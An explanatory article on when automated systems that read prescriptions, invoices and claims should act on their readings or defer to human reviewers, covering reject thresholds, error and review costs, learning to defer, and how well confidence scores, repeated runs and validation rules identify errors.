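# When should automated systems act on their own reading of text and escalate ambiguity to humans?

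## What does it mean to act on part of a text and hand over the rest?

Organisations receive a lot of text that somebody has to act on, such as prescriptions, invoices, interview transcripts and medical notes. Software now does much of the initial processing, turning documents into summaries or fields (single items of structured data, such as a dose, a date or an amount). A reading is the software's interpretation of the text, whether a value for a field, a label or a whole summary. One way to run such software is to let it act on readings with high confidence scores and pass the others to a person. Passing a reading to a person is called deferral, or escalation.

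The idea is much older than today's language models. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) dates it to the 1970s, though *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) cites a 1957 paper by Chow. Researchers have studied it under several names, including "selective classification", "classification with abstention" and "classification with a reject option".

Pharmacies are a small-scale example of the problem. An electronic prescription includes a line of free text on how to take the drug, which a technician retypes in a standard form that the patient can follow. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) splits such a direction into five components: verb, dose, route, frequency, and auxiliary information such as what the drug is for. "Take one tablet by mouth once daily" supplies the first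 four, and the fifth is optional, so a program can act on it.

"500 mg before procedure" gives a quantity and a rough time but no verb or route. The quantity is also in the wrong unit for someone taking tablets, because 500 mg could be one tablet or two, depending on their strength. Pais and colleagues suggest "take one tablet by mouth before procedure" as the clearer wording. A program can fill in the verb, the route and the number of tablets if it looks up the drug and the catalogue lists a 500 mg tablet. But that information comes from outside the text, and a program that writes "one tablet by mouth" without it is guessing. The catalogue also won't list how long before the procedure the patient should take the tablet, if the prescriber had a particular interval in mind.

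### Four ways to divide the work

Traditionally, a person reads everything. In a pharmacy, two people usually do, since a pharmacist checks what the technician typed. Pharmacies count near misses, which are errors the pharmacist catches before they reach the patient, as a measure of safety. At the other extreme, the machine acts on everything, and nobody notices a mistake until someone downstream encounters it.

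Deferral means acting on the parts of a text the system reads with high confidence and handing over the rest. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) describes automating the high-confidence fields of an invoice and routing the others to human review. The system decides field by field, so a clerk may see the tax number from an invoice whose date and total have already gone through. Uncertain cases need not go straight to a person. *Structuration Automatique de la Posologie en Français* (Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada et al., 2025) describes a system that converts French dosage instructions into fields with an older kind of extraction program and passes anything scored below 0.8 to a language model. This saves labour but leaves open what to do when the language model is also unsure.

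In a fourth arrangement, which is also common, the machine drafts and a person signs off every case. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers software that listens to a consultation and writes it up, healthcare organisations must make sure that users review and approve any output before further action. The system that Pais and colleagues built for Amazon Pharmacy also drafts for a technician, though it stops without a draft in roughly a fifth of cases. A person handles every case, as in the first arrangement, but starts from the machine's finished and plausible version.

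### Why a reading can be uncertain

Messy wording alone does not make a text ambiguous. Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018), in *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions*, examined 25,000 US prescriptions from a single day in July 2014 and found 832 ways of writing "take 1 tablet by mouth once daily". One was "1 (one) Tablet, Oral, QD". A pharmacist reads this without trouble (QD means every day), so a program that can't interpret it is at fault. A model may therefore be uncertain simply because it reads badly, as happens with unfamiliar abbreviations and poor scans.

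The other two reasons are problems with the text itself. It may have more than one reasonable reading, like the direction "daily, M W Friday (not daily)" in Yang and colleagues' sample. Or it may leave out something the reader needs, like a prescription for atenolol tablets that said only "BID" (twice daily), without the number of tablets. Both count as ambiguity in the broad sense, because even a better model couldn't resolve them from the same words. Somebody has to ask the author or find the answer in another record.

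Omissions seem to be far more common than conflicting or ambiguous text, at least in prescriptions. Yang and colleagues' reviewers flagged about 10% of the directions as likely to cause confusion or a call to the prescriber. Missing doses, sites of application and frequencies made up nearly 73% of the problems they recorded, while conflicting, ambiguous or nonsensical text made up only 3%. The sample is old, and the reviewers judged which directions would probably cause delays at a pharmacy without observing actual delays, so the 10% figure is less trustworthy than the finding that omissions were much more common.

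(A direction can also be perfectly clear and wrong. One prescription in the sample was for metronidazole tablets and told the patient to take 5 mL. A program could read "5 mL" correctly and with every justification for confidence. The mistake shows only when someone, or something, compares the direction with the drug.)

The right remedy depends on which reason applies. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model abstain or look the answer up when it lacks knowledge, and ask the user what they meant when the question is ambiguous. They add that answers can also vary without any fault, because some questions have several right answers, such as a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. Similarly, two good summaries of one interview can differ a lot, so a difference alone is not a sign that either is wrong.

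There is a tidy way to write the distinction down. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, start from the loss one should expect from a model's prediction, given the text as it arrived, and split it into three terms:

expected loss = specification uncertainty + epistemic uncertainty + residual uncertainty

Specification uncertainty is how much the best possible predictor would improve, on average, if it had the writer's full intent as well as the text. Epistemic uncertainty is how much worse the actual model does than that predictor when both have only the text. The residual is what would remain if the model were perfect and knew the intent. Clarification reduces specification uncertainty and a better model reduces epistemic uncertainty, but a system can avoid the residual only by making no prediction. The residual should be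 close to zero when a system extracts a dose from a prescription, because the writer's meaning determines the correct value. It is larger when the label is a forecast, such as whether an insurance claim will end in a dispute.

A single confidence score does not show these differences. A blurred scan and a missing dose might both score 0.6, although the first needs a cleaner scan and the second requires a phone call. Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 scoring methods on five language models, and on average every method became worse at separating good answers from bad when ambiguous questions were mixed with clear ones.

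### The terms, with numbers

Suppose that a system produces 1,000 readings, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its operator sets a threshold, the score at or above which the system accepts a reading and acts on it. The result might look like this:

| | Readings | Wrong when the system acts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (at or above the threshold) | 800 | 8 |
| Deferred to a person (below it) | 200 | none: the system does not act |
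| Total | 1,000 | 8 |

Coverage is the share of readings that the system accepts, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted readings, here 8 out of 800, or 1%. These eight are silent errors, which never reach a person because the system gave the wrong reading with high confidence. Nobody can see how many silent errors a working system makes, so estimating the number requires someone to determine the right answers for a sample of readings by hand.

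The 1% also leaves out the mistakes people make with the 200, so it isn't the error rate of the whole operation. If people got 5% of those wrong, they would add ten errors, more than the machine made.

Scores are calibrated when they match how often the readings are right, so about 90% of the readings scored 0.9 are correct. If the scores are calibrated, we can predict the selective risk by averaging the chance of error over the accepted readings. This risk is usually well below what the threshold seems to imply, because most accepted readings score above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the error rate could easily be 1% instead of 10%.

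Even with good calibration, someone has to choose the threshold. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), a paper on financial documents, the operator chooses an error budget, then uses documents with known answers to find a threshold that keeps selective risk within it. An operator can instead fix the coverage, which suits an office that knows how many cases its staff can handle in a day.

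The figures in the table are kind. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, worked with 13,859 fields that a language model had extracted from 800 receipts, a deliberately hard set on which automatic scoring marked only 49% of the values correct. With a budget of 10% error, his most practical procedure accepted about 32% of the fields. (Human annotators later put the error among the accepted fields at 1.3%, so the automatic scoring had been too harsh. What counts as "wrong" is itself something that somebody has to decide.)

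### Two jobs for people

"Human in the loop" can refer to two different jobs. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, says people can use its review service to step in when a model can't make a high-confidence prediction, or to audit the model's predictions on an ongoing basis.

AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Textract*, which explains how to connect a human review service to a form reader, gives an example using a form's pay date and mailing address. Reviewers get every pay date with a confidence below 60 out of 100, plus a random 5% of those above 90. The example doesn't send pay dates scored between 60 and 90 to anyone. If the software can't find a mailing address on the form, a person looks for it.

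Someone who resolves deferred cases knows that each one was deferred for a reason and has to find the answer, if necessary by calling the prescriber or the supplier. A person checking confident output has no such signal. In the table above, one accepted reading in 100 is wrong, and nothing marks it out. Sampling makes the checking manageable but leaves most of the errors in the batch. A 5% sample of the 800 accepted readings is 40 readings, and about two times in three it would contain none of the eight errors. Over enough batches, though, sampling can give a fair estimate of the error rate.

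Checking also exposes people to automation bias, which Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, define as using automated cues in place of a careful search for information. It produces errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. The opposite problem is under-reliance, where people override or ignore correct output. Both can occur in any arrangement where people see the machine's output, but avoiding them matters most in the fourth, where a person's sign-off is the only check before the draft is used.

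### The case for deferral, and the case against

The main argument for deferral is that it lets people concentrate on the difficult text. Much of the text that organisations receive is routine. In Yang and colleagues' sample, 25 standard instructions, out of 3,797 distinct ones, covered half of the prescriptions, while 3,223 appeared no more than three times each. A pharmacist who doesn't have to keep confirming "once daily" has more time to check a taper whose dose changes every two days. In the worked example, people look at 200 readings instead of 1,000, and those 200 should include most of the difficult ones.

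The main argument against it is that nobody looks at the silent errors, because the rule sends people to the 200 and not to the eight. Kumar considers a silently wrong value more dangerous than a visibly missing one. A blank field prompts somebody to fill it, but a wrong amount gets paid. Pais and colleagues give the example of a methotrexate direction that changes from 20 mg once weekly to 20 mg once daily. Every field is full and the sentence reads well, yet the patient takes seven times the intended amount, which can be fatal. A higher threshold would catch such a reading only if it scored lower than the correct readings around it, so a label on which the model scored "daily" at 0.99 would still go out.

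## How sure should a system be before it acts?

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort it takes to have a person look. Engineers first worked this out for machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a decision problem and assigned weights to each kind of error, to rejecting a character and to recognising it correctly. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) is the source of what engineers call Chow's rule. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state that the system finds the most likely answer and rejects the case if that answer's probability falls below a threshold, which is set by how bad an error is relative to a rejection.

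If a rejection does a fraction c of the harm an error does, the system should act when its reading has a probability above 1 − c of being right. With c = 0.2, that threshold is 0.8. Acting on a reading that is 85% likely to be right does, on average, 0.15 of the harm of an error, which is less than the 0.2 from a rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figure to point out that the system doesn't need an exact probability. It only has to determine whether the probability is above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

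Chow's rule puts one price on rejection and leaves out what happens afterwards. In an office, a person then reads the text, and that person sometimes gets it wrong too. Let p be the chance that the system's reading is right, L the cost of an error, r the cost of a review and h the reviewer's error rate. Acting costs (1 − p)L on average. Deferring costs r for the review, plus hL for the mistakes that the reviewer makes. The system should therefore act when

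(1 − p)L ≤ r + hL, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − r/L − h

Suppose that a review takes four dollars' worth of a clerk's time. The thresholds are then:

| Cost of an error (L) | Threshold if reviewers get 1% wrong | Threshold if reviewers get 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 0.988 | 0.948 |

The 5% column is probably more realistic, because the cases that reach a reviewer are the hard ones. Poor reviewers are a reason to defer less. If a reading has a 95% chance of being right and an error costs 200, acting on it costs 10 on average. A reviewer who errs 1% of the time lowers that to 6 (4 for the review and 2 for mistakes), but one who errs 5% of the time raises it to 14. Training the reviewers might be better than bypassing them, but until that happens the system should act.

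However large L becomes, the threshold never rises above 1 − h. Beyond that point the machine is more likely to be right than the person, and a review makes things worse. So for grave errors the reviewers' error rate matters more than the exact price of a mistake. Raising L from 200 to 2,000 moves the threshold by less than 0.02, while raising h from 1% to 5% moves it by 0.04. (A small move can still change the workload a lot, if many readings score between 0.97 and 0.988.)

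### Errors that cost different amounts

A single L assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose a system reads a direction as "once daily" and is 97% sure. If the other 3% belongs to "every morning", a mistake does almost no harm. If it belongs to "once weekly" and the drug is methotrexate, the patient could die. The system should therefore multiply the probability of each possible meaning by the penalty for missing it, and add up the results. If the methotrexate error has a penalty of 100,000, the expected penalty is 3,000 for acting and about 1,004 for deferring, so a person should look. The system can also accept "weekly" at a lower score than "daily" for such a drug, because a missed dose is usually less dangerous than a sevenfold one.

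For a yes-or-no decision, *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability threshold for acting as the loss from acting wrongly divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly holding back. In one of its cases, a college can offer academic support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support has a loss of 100 and a missed dropout has a loss of 1,000, so the college should offer support once the probability of dropping out reaches about 9%.

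Errors also add up across a document. If an invoice has ten fields and the system reads each one correctly 98% of the time, only 82% of invoices will be right in every field (0.98¹⁰), assuming that errors are independent. To get 98% of invoices fully right, each field would need to be about 99.8% accurate. If errors cluster, as they would on a bad scan, more invoices will be fully right at the same accuracy per field. Once a clerk has opened an invoice to check one field, checking another costs less. If the second check costs 0.50 instead of 4, the threshold for that field rises from 0.97 to about 0.988, with L at 200 and h at 1%. A system that decides field by field, without accounting for whether a clerk already has the invoice open, will escalate too few fields.

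### Waiting, and actions that someone can undo

Deferral takes time, and a patient may go without tablets in the meantime. The cost of waiting should be added to r. If a delay costs $10 on top of the $4 for the review, the threshold for acting when an error would cost $200 drops from 0.97 to 0.92. Holding an invoice that isn't due for a month costs nothing, so its threshold doesn't change.

Reversible actions also justify a lower threshold. Suppose that a wrong payment costs 200, but the bank lets the payer cancel within a day for 10, and the usual checks catch nine in ten wrong payments in that time. The average error then costs 29 (nine tenths of 10 plus a tenth of 200), and the threshold falls to about 0.85. The lower threshold is justified only if somebody is likely to notice the error in time. A pharmacy can easily replace a wrong label on a bottle of tablets while the bottle is still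 on the shelf, but if nobody spots the mistake by then, the patient takes the tablets. The pharmacy could therefore let a program draft the label and order the stock on a moderately confident reading, but require much more confidence before the bottle leaves.

An early example of a system built on these ideas is LookOut, a Microsoft program from the late 1990s. As Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes it, LookOut scanned each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit. Horvitz gives every combination of action and intention a value between 0 and 1, which might look like this (the numbers are only for illustration):

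| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With these values, asking is best when the probability is between about 0.29 and 0.75. Below that range, the system should do nothing, because a question would be a nuisance. Above it, the system should act without wasting time on a question. The values change with circumstances. For example, an unwanted appointment window is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should require a higher probability before opening one.

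When LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it could still open the calendar at the most likely week and leave the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends doing less when unsure as a general principle, because a correct but less precise action spares people the work of undoing a mistake. Similarly, a program that is sure of an invoice's supplier but not its amount could file the invoice under the right account without paying it.

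### When there aren't enough reviewers

Under the formula, an office may defer more readings than its staff can review. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a limit on the number of follow-ups is mathematically equivalent to a higher price for each one, which economists call a shadow price. The office therefore raises r until its staff have time for all the deferred readings.

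An office can also work backwards from its current threshold to find out what more reviewers would be worth. Suppose an error costs 200, reviewers err 1% of the time, and the office only has time to review readings scored below 0.90. Acting on a reading scored 0.90 costs 20 on average in errors, and a review would reduce that to 2. The next review would therefore save 18 and cost 4, so the office should hire more reviewers.

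A fixed threshold also works poorly when the workload fluctuates. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study social media platforms, where reviewers are extremely scarce. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. At busy times a fixed threshold fills the queue, and harmful posts stay up while they wait for review. It also lets through mistakes at quiet times that idle reviewers could have caught. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post for review only if the expected harm a review could prevent outweighs the delay to other posts, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations this did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. Their model assumes that reviewers are always right, so it probably overstates the value of a review.

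They also point out that the system gets the correct answer only for posts that somebody reviews. Some posts are therefore worth reviewing to improve the system's later decisions, even if the post itself hardly matters. Their algorithm reserves a little review capacity for such posts and never has more than one of them waiting at a time.

### Learning who should decide

So far h has been a single number, but people are good at some texts and bad at others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that looks for melanoma and is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. With an ordinary threshold, the program would send those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should decide them itself, even when it has low confidence.

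Madras and colleagues propose learning to defer, in which the system trains on the human's decisions as well as on the right answers, so that it learns when the human is likely to do better. They prove that Chow-style rejection is the special case in which the human does equally well on every case. They tested the method on data about criminal defendants and hospital patients, with a simulated decision-maker that had extra information but gave unreliable answers for one group, such as younger defendants. The trained system deferred less often on that group and more often on the others. At its best, it was more accurate than either the decision-maker or a model working alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate than the model.

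Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the ideal rule: defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case at hand. This is the formula above with r set to zero and h varying from text to text, though they also allow for a review cost. They train a single network with an extra "defer" output, and training rewards that output whenever the expert would have been right. The network can then defer on the cases that the expert handles well and use its capacity for the rest.

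How much Mozannar and Sontag's method gains over a simpler one depends on the task. The simpler method estimates the model's confidence and the expert's separately and goes with the higher one. On small photographs, with an expert simulated from real people's labels, the expert alone was 95.2% accurate, the simpler method 95.1% and Mozannar and Sontag's method 96.3%. The gap was smaller on a text task, sorting 24,783 tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. With one of the simulated experts, Mozannar and Sontag's method was 92.9% accurate and the simpler method 92.4%. On this evidence, most of the benefit for text seems to come from taking the human's error rate into account at all.

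Learning to defer also needs more data than a threshold does. It needs texts with known right answers, enough answers from each reviewer on such texts to show where that reviewer is weak, and new answers when the staff change. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that earlier methods require a human prediction for every training case and ignore both workload limits and the fact that some errors are worse than others. Their method needs only one expert's answer per case. In simulated fraud reviews, with teams of nine artificial analysts rather than working reviewers, it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives.

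### Can a model apply the rule itself?

A language model may not decide well when to ask a human, even if it is told the penalty for errors. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with penalties for wrong answers that ranged from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models, mostly from 2025, answered almost everything, even when their stated confidence was far below that. Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves to each model's stated confidence, which improved the scores of all ten models they tested on a set of very hard exam questions. Under the heavier penalties, every model still scored below zero, which is what it would have scored by declining every question, because its stated confidence was far too high.

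*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise found that frontier models were "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt stated the penalties. Models learned to adjust their caution to the size of the penalty when training deducted points for wrong answers and gave zero for abstaining.

Newer models answer more questions correctly, but they are not reliably better at declining questions they can't answer. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which had no proper answer because information was missing or a premise was false. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5, but it declined only 62% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 80% for GPT-5. When errors were weighted by their consequences, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5. Yamin and colleagues describe frontier models as imperfect but fairly coherent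 decision-makers. However, the small models they tested often acted against their stated beliefs until the researchers trained them not to. An organisation might run small models like these on its own computers to keep medical records in-house.

An operator can avoid most of this by having the model supply only the reading and a score, and using a line of ordinary code to compare the score with the threshold. How much each kind of mistake matters is then written down where someone can check it. The score still has to be accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class to limit the damage.

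### Errors that nobody wants to price

Everything above requires someone to measure the harm of an error and the effort of a review in the same unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, acknowledge that this is difficult in some applications. It is easy enough for invoices, but harder when a system reads benefit claims and a misreading leads to a letter accusing an honest person of fraud. Many people would refuse to say how many clerk-hours that harm is worth, and would find it wrong to try.

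One way to avoid the question is to choose a maximum error rate, or a fixed share of cases to automate, and never mention a price. Franc and colleagues prove that this leads to the same kind of strategy as pricing does. In all three versions the system acts when the expected loss is below some cut-off, and only the way of choosing the cut-off differs. The price can therefore be recovered from the threshold t:

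L = r / (1 − h − t)

If a review costs 4 and reviewers are wrong 1% of the time, a threshold of 0.95 implies that a false accusation costs 100, as much as 25 reviews. A threshold of 0.98 implies that it costs 400. Horvitz makes the same point about users who typed their own thresholds into LookOut, writing that their choices "imply a deeper implicitly assumed expected-utility model".

This reply is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't show that anyone endorses the trade-off. An office that picked 0.95 because the queue was too long never decided that preventing a false accusation was worth 25 reviews, and working out the figure is useful mainly because it may lead the office to reconsider its threshold. People who can't put a number on the trade-off can often still rank harms. Lei and colleagues weighted errors by showing language models four questions at a time and asking which failure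 would have the worst consequences and which the mildest. The resulting ranking agreed fairly well with that of 25 human annotators (a correlation of 0.71). A ranking can show that a false accusation is worse than a late payment, but not how many reviews preventing the accusation is worth.

The exact price matters least for the worst errors. The threshold lies between 0.988 and 0.99 whether the accusation costs 2,000 or 200,000, because at those prices nearly all of the gap between the threshold and certainty comes from the reviewers' own mistakes. An office that can't agree on the price can still measure how often its reviewers are wrong.

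The objection is stronger when it concerns who suffers from the errors. The formula adds up losses regardless of who bears them, but the office saves the reviewer's time while the claimant receives the letter. In Mozannar and Sontag's experiment with tweets, the classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 0.23 higher for those in African-American English than for others. The simulated human's gap was only 0.03. When the simpler method divided the tweets between the classifier and the human by confidence, the gap grew to 0.45. An operator who looked only at the total loss from errors would have missed this gap.

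Someone might also hold that people are owed a human decision on an accusation of fraud, however accurate the machine is. This view doesn't depend on how harmful errors are, so no value of L can represent it. An organisation that accepts it should have humans make all such decisions. It will still have to decide how long reviewers spend on each claim, which also trades staff time against the risk of a false accusation.

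## How can a system tell which of its readings to trust?

A threshold catches a wrong reading only if that reading gets a low score. Suppose an invoice shows a net amount of 1,240.00, tax of 248.00 and a total of 1,488.00, and a model puts 1,240.00 in the field for the total. If that reading gets a high score, the office underpays its supplier by 248.00, and no clerk sees the field. The score can come from the model, a second reading of the document, a search of the page or rules about what the value should be. Each of these catches some errors, but most would miss this one.

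### Ranking and calibration

A useful score is higher for right readings than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this is ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows what share of the right readings and what share of the wrong ones a system would accept at each threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right reading has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

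A model that scores every reading 0.9 and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5, so no threshold can separate its errors from its correct readings. In *Automating data extraction in meta-research*, Simsa, Buts and colleagues (2026) had five language models extract 18 facts from each of 43 psychology papers. GPT-5.2's stated confidence averaged 0.911 and 91.0% of its answers were right, but its AUC was only 0.630. The averages matched because the model was too cautious on some answers and too confident on others.

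A high AUC can also mislead. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds where on the page each extracted value came from, then scores both the value and the location. In one test the location score had an AUC of 0.98, but the system accepted only 1% of the fields, because its model had found the right location for only 2% of them and nearly all the scores were correctly low. An operator therefore needs to see the coverage and the selective risk at the threshold the system will use.

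### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes a value in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) combines these probabilities into one score using the geometric mean, which gives a low-probability token more weight than an ordinary average would. For tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60, the geometric mean is 0.835 and the ordinary average is 0.857.

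These probabilities measure how predictable the text is, and a wrong value can be very predictable. If optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns the image of a page into text, reads a smudged 3 as an 8, a model that works from this text will copy the 8 with high probability. On the invoices Kumar studied, the average token probability had an AUC of only 0.705. The net amount in the example is legible, so the model would probably copy it with high probability too.

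The same score can also mean different things in different parts of a document. Shrestha and Kim used GPT-4.1 to extract drugs, conditions and side effects from 1,000 US drug labels, and another language model judged which items were right. With a 5% limit on errors, the system could accept everything from the sections on adverse reactions. In the sections on drug interactions, it needed a cut-off above 0.999, which rejected 60% of the items. No cut-off met the limit in the sections on use in children, where only 74% of the items were right.

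Many operators can't get token probabilities. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed* quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models don't support them. Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the probabilities came back empty when the output had to follow a fixed schema, which is how extraction systems usually request fields.

Any model will state a confidence if the prompt asks for one. The five models that Simsa and colleagues tested stated average confidences between 0.91 and 0.96. The AUC, which measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.56 for GPT-5 mini to 0.77 for Claude Opus 4.6. Even at 0.77, a wrong answer gets a higher confidence than a right one almost a quarter of the time. Simsa and colleagues conclude that stated confidence can help decide what a person should review first but isn't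 enough by itself.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state a probability for each answer. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and honestly stating 25% earns 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105). Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but one of the newest small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, came last with 0.367. Some of the questions were peculiar, such as one about the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, so these results are weaker evidence about reading documents than those of Simsa and colleagues.

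A model's stated confidence seems to be unreliable partly because of how the model produces it. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that three open-weight models had one internal signal that tracked accuracy and another, essentially unrelated, that tracked stated confidence. Stated confidence became even less accurate when the model reasoned through the problem in the same response. Adjusting the second signal to match the first improved calibration substantially, but this requires access to the model's internals.

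### Why repeated runs miss a repeated error

Language models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so two runs on the same document can give different values. A system can run the model five times and use the share of runs that agree as its confidence score. This works when the model's answer varies between runs. If the model reads a smudged amount correctly 70% of the time and as one particular wrong amount the other 30%, five independent runs will all agree on the wrong amount only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵).

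Running a model repeatedly on the same text measures how much its answers vary, so it can't distinguish a consistent error from a consistently correct reading. Suppose a model mistakes the net amount for the total 99% of the time. Five runs will then all agree on the wrong amount 95% of the time (0.99⁵). Fifty runs would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives that answer.

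In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each quiz or science question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same wrong meaning as the original answer. A method that used agreement to detect errors had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. Random scores would get about 0.5. Token probabilities did little better on self-consistent errors (0.46 to 0.63). Larger models made fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Agreement is therefore a worse guide for larger models, because it can't detect a larger share of their errors.

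Consistency was also a poor guide to accuracy in *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports using GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B*. GPT-4o gave identical ratings in 97.6% of data points over three runs, but correctly classified only 7 of the 20 findings that were "unlikely", "possible" or "likely". Kumar found that agreement across five runs had an AUC of 0.744 on invoices, barely better than token probabilities, which need only one run. Five runs also allow only six different scores, so an operator has few thresholds to choose from.

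A different model might not share the first one's errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of a smaller Qwen model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. It found that the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, and that more accurate models had more errors in common. Even at that rate, a second model could repeat few of the first one's errors. If it is right on 80% of them and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of the rest, it repeats only 12%, and disagreement would expose the other 88%.

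Taking a vote among models is less promising than deferral. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. With deferral, the second model only has to disagree with the first, and a person can then find out which is right. This creates extra work for that person whenever the second model is the one that is wrong.

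### Reading the same document in two ways

Kumar gets two readings of each document from GPT-4o by giving it two different tasks. With the Hunter prompt, the model looks for the value of each named field. With the Mapper prompt, it scans the whole document and lists the values that stand out. Hunter tends to invent values for fields that the document doesn't contain, because the prompt requires an answer. Mapper tends to miss values that aren't visually prominent. A field deserves less trust if the two values differ, or if only Hunter produced one. The method needs two calls per document, however many fields there are.

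This could well catch the error in the example, since Mapper would probably list both 1,240.00 and 1,488.00 with their labels. It would be less likely to help if the supplier had printed "Total" beside the net amount. Both prompts go to the same model, so something misleading on the page can cause errors in both readings.

### Checking the value against the page

A system can search the document's text for each value the model extracted. If the value isn't there, the model may have made it up. This check doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but it wrongly flags values that the model has correctly reformatted, such as "5 March 2026" turned into "2026-03-05". In the data that Harikrishnan and colleagues used, a search found no match for 7.5% of all fields, and for 688 of the 1,263 in one currency column.

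Short values have the opposite problem, because a "2" may appear a dozen times on a receipt. Gurram divides the match score by the number of equally good matches, so a value that appears in four places gets a quarter of the score. Even a unique match shows only that the value is on the page, not that it belongs in the field, so the net amount in the example would pass this check.

A model trained to point to the source of each value can do better than a text search. Harikrishnan and colleagues trained one that found the right place for 85% of fields on familiar kinds of document, compared with 57% for text search. On an unfamiliar printed form whose values appeared exactly as extracted, text search did better, at 69% to the model's 59%. Commercial systems also have difficulty locating the exact words. In *ExtractBench* (2026), which gives credit only if both the value and its source are right,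 the best system scored 84.9% for finding the page but only 46.4% for finding the words.

Scan quality is also a signal. OCR software reports its confidence in each word, and Kumar found that OCR signals alone predicted errors slightly better than token probabilities did. Kumar's explanation is that extraction errors usually start with problems in the document, such as blurred print, which OCR confidence measures directly.

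Fixed rules are the oldest check and the one most likely to catch the error in the example. If the system has read the tax correctly, its reading will fail a rule that net plus tax must equal the total, however confident the model was. Similarly, a pharmacy can stop every direction for daily methotrexate. Rules can also catch mistakes in the original text, such as the prescription for 5 mL of a tablet, which a score for reading accuracy would miss.

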